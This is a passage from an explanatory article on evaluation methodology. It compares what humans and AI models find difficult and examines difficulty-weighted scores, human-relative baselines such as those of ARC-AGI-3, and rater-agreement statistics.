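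These figures understate the link, because many models answered "strangers" far more often than people did. Suppose models are right on 90% of conversations between strangers and 20% of those between acquaintances, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each group, while people do equally well on both. Combining the groups would then reduce a correlation of 0.6 within each group to about 0.24. Girard and colleagues calculated the correlations within each group and got 0.61 for text, 0.58 for audio and 0.44 for video.

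People match other people about that well when the format changes. A conversation's difficulty for people in one format correlated at 0.33 to 0.61 with its difficulty for different people in another. However, neither people nor the best model did reliably better than chance on the text versions, so the correlation of 0.61 there must come from impressions that people and models share, many of which are wrong.

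### Opinions about difficulty

The link between difficulty for people and difficulty for models is often weakest when researchers use a person's opinion of an item, or some feature of its wording, instead of how people did on it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset. It compared these estimates with school grade levels, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the length of questions and answers.

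Most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems, but the correlation for answer length was −0.28 in a general knowledge test. The correlation for the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in one mathematics set and −0.08 in another. The estimates from models were far more consistent. Newer models that were not used to make these estimates did steadily worse from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

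Reasoning steps were also a poor guide to difficulty in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, where only three of twelve models had scores that followed the difficulty labels. Yet the hardest of the four kinds of question were largely the same across models. Numerical questions had the lowest average score, and they were also the hardest for the one non-specialist who tried 60 of the items. So the kinds of task that are hard for people may also be hard for models, even when difficulty labels on individual items are of little use.

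*Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) compared both kinds of human measure on the same sentence pairs. Three language models tended to be less accurate and less confident during training on pairs that raters disagreed about more. Sentence length, rare words and readability together explained less than 5% of the variation in rater disagreement and less than 10% of the variation in each measure of model difficulty.

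Agreement among human raters does not always predict which items are hard for a classifier. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled results on the automatic marking of pupils' short answers. Lower agreement between human markers on a question did not reliably mean that language models matched the markers less well. The estimated effect was near zero but very uncertain, so a modest link remains possible.

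A tester can't save money by asking a language model, instead of human raters, how hard people would find an item. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agreed more with one another about difficulty but got no closer to students' actual results.

### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Two test-takers can have the same accuracy and fail on different items. Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied to people and image classifiers, compares their mistakes. It is kappa again, except that two test-takers count as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 90% of items and their mistakes are independent, they would be expected to agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of items, so 82% agreement scores zero. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that the measure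 ignores which wrong label each test-taker gave.

Scores for people and image models are usually low. *LAION-C* (2025) reports scores of 0.15 to 0.45 on pictures unlike the models' training data. But a gap in accuracy between the person and the model also lowers the score. If a person is right on 95% of items and a model on 70%, the score can't exceed 0.22, even if the model fails on every item the person misses. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that such gaps explain at least part of the low scores in earlier work.

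The video experiment largely avoids this problem because V-JEPA2 and people were almost equally accurate. Their majority answers still differed on 26.4% of videos. If their mistakes were independent, they would have differed on more than a third, so they do share some errors. When Li and colleagues split the raters into two halves, the majority answers differed on only 4.8% of videos. This comparison is demanding because the majority answer of about fifty people is much steadier than any one person's.

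Models also shared more mistakes with each other than with people. When at least one of two models got a video wrong, both did 41% of the time on average. For a model paired with the human majority, the figure was 26%, compared with roughly 15% expected by chance.

### Why the two kinds of difficulty differ

Some tasks require people and models to do different things. In the newspaper puzzle Spelling Bee, players make words from seven letters and must use one particular letter in every word. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compares language models with 10,000 human players on each of 58 puzzles. The task involves producing words rather than classifying them, but the human data are unusually precise.

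The correlation between how hard a word was for people and whether a model missed it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model. The true correlation may be stronger, because each model setting tried each puzzle only once. Long words were only slightly harder for people, whose success rate was 1.3 times as high on four-letter words as on words of seven letters or more. For the weakest models, the success rate was about 71 times as high on the four-letter words.

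In the video experiment, V-JEPA2 and people differed mainly on videos that required predicting what would happen next. They disagreed on 26.8% of those videos, but on only 10.5% of the few videos in which the target object had already made contact when the video stopped.

Whether items hard for people are also hard for a model depends on the model's strength as well. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human attempts had succeeded. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles that no human attempt had solved and 46.8% of those that all three had solved. The much weaker Mistral 7B solved too few in any group to show a clear pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that no human attempt had solved.

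A model that gets nearly every item right or nearly every item wrong can show a low correlation between human difficulty and its own errors, because its results barely vary. In Tan and colleagues' mathematics test, two commercial models got every item right, so there was no correlation to calculate. As models improve, the few remaining errors matter more, and an average over older models may be a poor guide to those errors.

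Training can strengthen or weaken the link between what people find hard and what classifiers find hard. A classifier trained on raters' labels can learn the raters' confusions, which makes its errors more like theirs. But models trained on similar text or pictures can share weaknesses that people lack. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, classifiers' mistakes remained more like each other's than like people's, even when the classifiers were trained on different raters' labels or had different network designs.

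### What human-based weights miss

A correlation of 0.38 is too weak for human difficulty to identify most of a model's hard items. If both kinds of difficulty follow a bell curve and correlate at that level, only 37% of the items in the hardest fifth for people are also in the hardest fifth for the model, and 29% are in the model's easier half.

If the fifth of items that people find hardest count three times, the model's hardest fifth rises from 20% to 25% of the total weight. It would rise to 43% if people and the model found the same items hardest. But 63% of the model's hardest items are not among those people find hardest, so they get no extra weight, and their share of the total falls from 12.6% to 9%. Failures on those items would therefore lower the weighted score less than they lower plain accuracy.

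Success on the scans doctors find hard is better evidence of a classifier's ability only if human difficulty predicts where classifiers fail, and often it does so only loosely. This does not weaken the argument that doctors most need help with those scans.

### Mistakes on items everyone finds easy

Weighting a test by human difficulty gives almost no weight to items that nearly everyone gets right, so it hides failures on those items most completely. On average, 91% of Spelling Bee players found the word "data" when it was possible, but the models missed it in 94% of their attempts. The models also usually missed "papa", "toon" and "illicit". Tuck and Verma suspect that repeated letters and unusual spellings make the models less likely to produce such words. Players could use hints, which may have raised their scores, but hints alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

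There is a good case for giving more weight to mistakes on items people find easy, because people decide where to check a classifier's work partly by what they would find difficult themselves. Suppose a reviewer rechecks the 20 hard items in the earlier test and corrects three quarters of the classifier's mistakes on them, but trusts it on the 80 easy ones. Classifier A makes 2 errors on easy items and 12 on hard ones, and 5 remain after review. Classifier B makes 8 and 7, and about 10 remain. Tripling the weight of hard items puts B ahead, although B would leave the hospital or website with about twice as many uncorrected mistakes.

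Mistakes on easy items can also reveal that a classifier has learned the wrong thing. Lalor and colleagues ask whether a model that does well on hard examples but badly on easy ones has learned anything. They point to earlier findings that models could do well on sentence-pair tests without the first sentence, even though the task is to judge how the two sentences are related. Items on which all raters agree are useful for finding such problems because their labels are usually reliable, so a mismatch is more likely to be a classifier error.

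The case for giving easy items extra weight is weaker when users see each item beside its label. Someone who sees a photograph of a cat labelled "truck" can correct it at once, but may not notice a subtle mistake on a difficult scan. The extra weight makes most sense when no one checks the classifier's labels, or when people check only the items that look hard to them.

Penalising these mistakes more heavily means giving easy items more weight, the reverse of difficulty weighting. Most of that weight would go to items the classifier gets right anyway. A tester can avoid this by reporting the error rate on unanimous items separately, but measuring a low rate takes many items. A classifier that fails on 1% of easy items has a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. With 300 easy items, that chance falls to 5%.

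## Scoring a model relative to human performance on the same items

A model's failure on an easy item stands out because people would have got it right. Human-relative scores extend this comparison to the whole test by reporting the model's result as a difference from, or a ratio to, the human baseline, which is how well people did on the same items. Some of these scores are equivalent to weighting items by difficulty.

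### Subtracting the human result or dividing by it

Write hᵢ for the share of raters who get item i right. Subtracting it item by item and averaging gives

average of (cᵢ − hᵢ) = accuracy − average of hᵢ

The last term is the same for every classifier, so subtraction shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. Division can change the ranking because it weights the items differently. If the score is the average of cᵢ/hᵢ, a right answer scores 1/hᵢ and a wrong one scores 0, so each item has a weight of 1/hᵢ. An item that one rater in ten gets right counts ten times as much as one that every rater gets right. This is the same as weighting by inverse solve rate, except that the solve rate comes from people instead of models.

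The score also depends on whether the division comes before or after the averaging. Suppose raters correctly classify 95% of the easy items in the 80/20 test and 70% of the hard ones, so the human baseline is 90%.

| Score | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 85% |
| Accuracy minus human accuracy | −4 points | −5 points |
| Accuracy divided by human accuracy | 95.6% | 94.4% |
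| Average of the item-by-item ratios | 93.5% | 94.4% |

B leads only in the last row, where a hard item counts 1.36 times as much as an easy one. The two ratios rank the classifiers in opposite orders, but someone who reads that B reaches "94% of human performance" can't tell which ratio the tester used.

Item-by-item ratios are also unstable when there are few raters. With three raters, an item's weight can only be 1, 1.5 or 3, and if all three get it wrong the weight is undefined because the ratio divides by zero.

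### From Atari to ARC-AGI-3

Human-relative scores became common in the 2010s, when researchers trained programs to play dozens of Atari video games. Each game counts points in its own way, so they put the results on one scale:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

Random play scores 0 on this scale and the human tester scores 1. Each game point raises the scaled score more in games where the human barely beats random play. A few such games can dominate the average, so researchers often reported the median score across games instead.

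In a classification test, the same correction for chance makes the weights rise much more steeply with difficulty. With two labels, guessing is right half the time, so an item's weight becomes 1/(h − 0.5). An item that 60% of raters get right then counts five times as much as one that all raters get right, compared with 1.7 times without the correction. If fewer than half the raters are right, the weight is negative and a correct answer lowers the score.

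A current example from outside classification is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules of each game as they go. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the score for a completed level at

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15. If people need 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25%. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players, or the slower of the two middle players if their number is even.

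Division has the opposite effect here from its effect on accuracy. People take more actions on long or hard levels, so a wasted action lowers the score less there. A model that takes 6 actions where people take 5 loses 31 points on that level, while one that takes 51 where people take 50 loses 4. Hard levels get their extra weight from a separate rule that multiplies each level's score by its position in the game. In a game with five levels, the last one makes up a third of the total.

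Those weights reflect how the designers planned for difficulty to rise, which doesn't always match how hard players find the levels. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a six-level game in which two of the eleven players couldn't get past the second level, while most of those who did finished the game. The sixth level still counts three times as much as the second.

The baseline leaves out players who failed. On the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one nine-level game, only two of fourteen players reached the end, so the baseline for the last level could come only from those two. A score of 100% therefore means matching the typical successful player on every level, which is much better than the typical player does.

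ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline, but switched to the median because one lucky run could set an unreasonably high standard. At the same time, it raised the cap from 1 to 1.15 so that a strong player with one poor level could still reach 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a point.

### How chance produces a superhuman model

A common way to look for superhuman performance is to compare the model with people on the items that people found hard. If the same human answers are used both to select those items and to score the people, the comparison is biased against the people.

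Suppose five raters and a model label the same 1,000 equally hard items, and each is right 80% of the time, judged against an independent reference. Sorting the items by how many raters got them right gives the following result.

| Raters who were right | Expected number of items | Raters' accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 328 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 410 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 205 | 60% | 80% |
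| 0 to 2 | 58 | 38% | 80% |

The model appears to beat the human raters by 42 points on the 58 "hardest" items and lose to them by 20 points on the 328 "easiest". Neither gap is real, because all the items are equally hard and the model is exactly as good as each rater. The raters score only 38% on the "hardest" items because the tester chose items on which they happened to do badly.

The remedy is to use one group of raters to find the hard items and another to set the baseline. In this example, the second group would score 80% in every row. When items do differ in difficulty, fresh raters show how much of the difficulty is real. If 800 of the 1,000 items are easy (95% of answers right) and 200 are hard (70%), about 34 items will have two or fewer right answers from the first five raters. Those raters score 36% on these items, while new raters would score 71%, which is still well below their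 90% average across all items.

If no new raters are available, a tester can split the existing ones in half, sort the items using one half's answers, score the other half, and then swap the two. A large panel also reduces the problem. With fifty raters who are right 80% of the time, almost no item would have 25 or fewer right answers by chance.

The same effect complicates a recommendation in *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) to report a model's agreement with people separately for contested and uncontested items. The paper uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, with five human labels per pair. Overall, the language model Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the human majority about as well as people agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.70 on a scale that corrects for chance). Splitting the items by how much the raters agreed changed this result. The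 last column below adds a sixth rater from the invented example, who is as good as the other five and chooses between two labels.

| Raters who chose the majority label | Human agreement with the majority | Claude 3 Sonnet | Invented sixth rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| Four | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Three or fewer | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Elangovan and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent match between models and the human majority comes from noisy labels. They support this with a simulation in which a program that labels at random seems to do as well as people when most items are contested. When two raters disagree, a third label can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other.

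That is a good argument against relying on the overall figure, but it doesn't show that the model is worse than a person on clear items, because the human column only repeats how the groups were defined. The invented sixth rater, who is no different from the others, also scores below the human column on the unanimous items and above it on the contested ones. Judging whether 89% is good or bad would require labels from a real sixth person.

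### When the same raters supply the labels

A similar bias arises when the raters' majority vote is the reference label, because each rater's own vote helps decide that label. If three raters choose between two labels and are each right 80% of the time, each of them matches the majority on 84% of items. A model that is just as accurate matches it on only 74%, so it looks ten points worse than the raters.

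Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this by leaving out one rater at a time. Their test decides whether a language model can replace human raters:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
2. Count how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
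3. Test statistically whether the model's figure is higher than the person's figure minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

The test needs at least three raters and usually between 50 and 100 items. Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Within the dataset of skin lesion photographs, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

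In effect, the test gives contested items less weight. When three raters choose between two labels, leaving one rater out leaves two to compare against. If those two disagree, any answer matches exactly one of them, so the model and the left-out rater tie and the item doesn't affect the gap between them. A model that always gives the majority's label, even when the majority is wrong, gets the best possible result.

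The allowance can also be very generous. With two labels and raters who are right 80% of the time, the expected gap between the person's figure and the model's is 0.6 times the difference in their accuracy. A coin flip is right 50% of the time, so its expected gap is 0.18, within the allowance for experts. It would usually fail on 100 items because of random variation, but it would probably pass on several thousand.

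*AltRA-Test*, a successor to this test, is stricter in that case. It also works when different people label different items, as is usual in crowdsourcing. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how far agreement among the three falls. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. In the coin-flip example, chance-corrected agreement would fall from 0.36 to 0.12, a drop of 0.24, but the rule allows a drop of only 0.064. To pass in this example, a model would need to be right at least 72% of the time.

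Its results suggest that replacing a person with a model is often unjustified. Eighteen models were tested on up to twenty datasets each, for 201 combinations of model and dataset. Models passed in 71 of these with the standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose when the model replaced a person. On CIFAR-10H, accuracy can be checked against labels from outside the panel. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average rater passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

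Both tests measure how well a model fits in with a group of raters. In simulations where a larger and a smaller group held different views, a model that followed the larger group passed *AltRA-Test* at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel. Running the test separately within each group, with enough raters from each, addresses this problem. The test is also unsuitable where people hardly agree, because the permitted drop grows with disagreement. Random labels began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so the recommended minimum agreement is 0.2.

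### How many raters a model is worth

A hospital that asks three doctors to read each scan needs to know how a model compares with all three together. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure for this called rater equivalence, or survey equivalence, which is the size of the smallest panel of raters that scores as well as the model. To calculate it, researchers divide the raters into a benchmark group, whose labels form panels of different sizes, and an evaluation group, whose labels are used to score both the panels and the model.

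Suppose there are two labels and raters are right 80% of the time. One rater matches a randomly chosen evaluation rater on 68% of items. The majority vote of three matches on 73.8%, and that of five on 76.5%. A model that is right 90% of the time matches on 74%, so it is worth about three raters. A poor method of combining the panel's votes weakens the panel and makes the model look better, so Resnick and colleagues use a statistical method that draws on the whole dataset to predict the next vote from a given set of votes.

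They score against one evaluation rater at a time and average the results, so a classifier again earns credit equal to the share of raters who chose its answer. If they scored against the majority vote of a large panel instead, a classifier that removes a comment would get nearly full credit even if only 60% of people found it unacceptable.

This advice is for questions of judgment. If an item has a right answer and every mistake does the same harm, Resnick and colleagues recommend using the true label, and they prove that no fixed panel size can reliably replace it. They also consider cases where there is a right answer but obvious mistakes are worse, which is another reason to give easy items more weight. For example, a hospital may face more blame for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have seen than one that 60% would have seen.

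The example also shows why agreement between raters does not limit how well a model can do, although researchers often call it a ceiling. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items, but a model that is always right agrees with either of them on 80%. The model's agreement is higher because only the rater makes mistakes in that comparison.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) also reports that a model can agree with raters more than they agree with each other, in simulations where the model had to learn from the raters' noisy labels. Two simulated raters labelled 1,000 training items between them, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The trained model's average F1 against the raters was 0.67, while the raters' F1 against each other was 0.58. The model had learned the pattern behind the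 labels without copying the random errors.

In simulations by Richie and colleagues, the model could score above the agreement between raters when the raters had different thresholds for saying yes, and below it when the model lacked information the raters had used. They cite an earlier survey that found 20 real systems, across six papers, that exceeded the agreement between raters. Simulations with more agreement between raters tended to produce higher model scores, so agreement still helps predict performance.

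When individual raters supply the reference labels, a model gets the highest possible score by always giving each item's most popular answer, which would score 80% in this example. A tester who stops at 68% because the model has "reached human agreement" would miss much of the possible improvement.

### Whose performance counts as human

An item's difficulty for humans depends on who rates it, so any score that uses human difficulty does too. Suppose 90% of specialists label a scan correctly but only 45% of crowd workers do. If each item's weight is 1 divided by human accuracy, the scan gets a weight of 1.1 with specialists as the baseline and 2.2 with crowd workers. Similarly, a post written in a dialect may be clear to people who speak it but puzzling to others. If raters don't speak the dialect, the post gets extra weight as a hard item, and its reference label may also be wrong.

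Resnick and colleagues cite earlier research in which algorithms that did well against crowd workers' labels did worse against labels from other groups. They recommend that evaluation raters represent the people whose judgment matters for the task. The benchmark raters can come from a different group. When students mark each other's homework, for example, a tester could compare a program with panels of students, using a professor's marks to score both. If several groups have a stake in the result, a tester can report a separate score for each.

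A developer who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can pick the one that makes its model look best. Even if the developer doesn't intend this, two reasonable baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from the same foundation, listed human performance as 100%. A blog post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues that the foundation's technical paper implies a figure of about 53%. A model that solved 60% of the puzzles would score 40 percentage points below the first baseline and about 7 points above the second.

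The best protection is to choose the human comparison group and the threshold before the test and publish both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, includes human baselines among its 28 criteria. It objects to claims such as "above human average" that don't define the people's level of expertise. Under the standard, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and whether the thresholds were set before or after the test. These rules improve reporting, but a well-reported baseline can still be a poor one.

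Even with a well-chosen baseline, a single overall figure can hide large differences between kinds of items. The video model that Li and colleagues tested scored one point below people overall, but 11.8 points above them on one kind of scene and 11.8 below on another.

### Raters who use AI tools

Crowd workers can now paste an item into a chatbot and copy its answer. When they do, the human baseline partly measures the chatbot's performance, and items may look easy because the chatbot answers them correctly. Raters who use the same chatbot also copy the same mistakes, so a hard item can get a unanimous wrong label.

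Suppose raters working alone get 70% of hard two-label items right, while a chatbot gets 90%. If 40% of the raters copy the chatbot's answers, measured human accuracy rises to 78%. With three raters per item, at least two will have copied the chatbot on 35% of items, so its answer becomes the reference label for those items. The chatbot would match 88% of all the reference labels, while another model that was just as accurate but made different mistakes would match only 79%.

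Supervising the raters prevents most of this. ARC Prize tested its players in person at a centre in San Francisco, which makes hidden use of a chatbot much harder. When raters work online, testers can include a few items that popular models are known to get wrong in a particular way and look for raters who make the same mistakes. People working with AI tools can be a legitimate baseline if they are the realistic alternative to the model, as long as the tester reports that they used those tools and gets the reference labels from elsewhere.

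### When the model is better than the raters

Human-relative scores become less informative once models do better than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, when the model could keep its own reasoning between moves, its scores at six effort settings ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. The range was narrow partly because the metric caps credit for beating people by a wide margin. At its highest effort setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. With a simpler setup that let it carry forward only its own notes, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so whether the model seemed ahead of people or well behind them depended on the setup.

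Difficulty weights can't reliably separate the strongest models. A classifier that gets every item right scores 100% whatever the weights are, and one that gets nearly every item right may be losing points mainly where the reference label is wrong. Separating these models requires harder items, and more accurate labels than the raters can supply. The weights can still show where people would benefit most from help.

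Raters can sometimes be used to measure a model that is more accurate than they are. Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, starts with how often the raters agree. If two raters agree on 68% of two-label items and make independent mistakes, each must be right about 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The majority of three such raters is right on 89.6% of items. If a model matches that majority on 87% of items, the correction for label errors gives

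(0.87 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.208) = 0.967

The model is then right on about 97% of items, far more than any of the raters. Lehner's full method also estimates how likely each label is on each item. In simulations, it often gave reasonable results with only fifty items and three raters.

The method assumes that every item has one right answer, that raters are equally accurate and err independently, and that all items are equally hard. Difficulty weighting assumes instead that items differ in difficulty. In the 80/20 test, the method would estimate the raters' overall accuracy at 91%, close to the true 90%. But it would apply that 91% to every item, even though raters are right only 70% of the time on the hard ones. It can therefore give a fair estimate of a model's total score while greatly overstating how certain the labels are on the hard items, which affect a difficulty-weighted score most.

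The model's mistakes must also be independent of the raters', as with the earlier correction for label errors. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which 10% of the labels are wrong, and a classifier that is right 80% of the time matches as many labels as a perfect one because it repeats every wrong label. Collecting more votes from the same kind of rater can't reveal the difference between these classifiers, but biopsies or later scans for even a sample of the items could.
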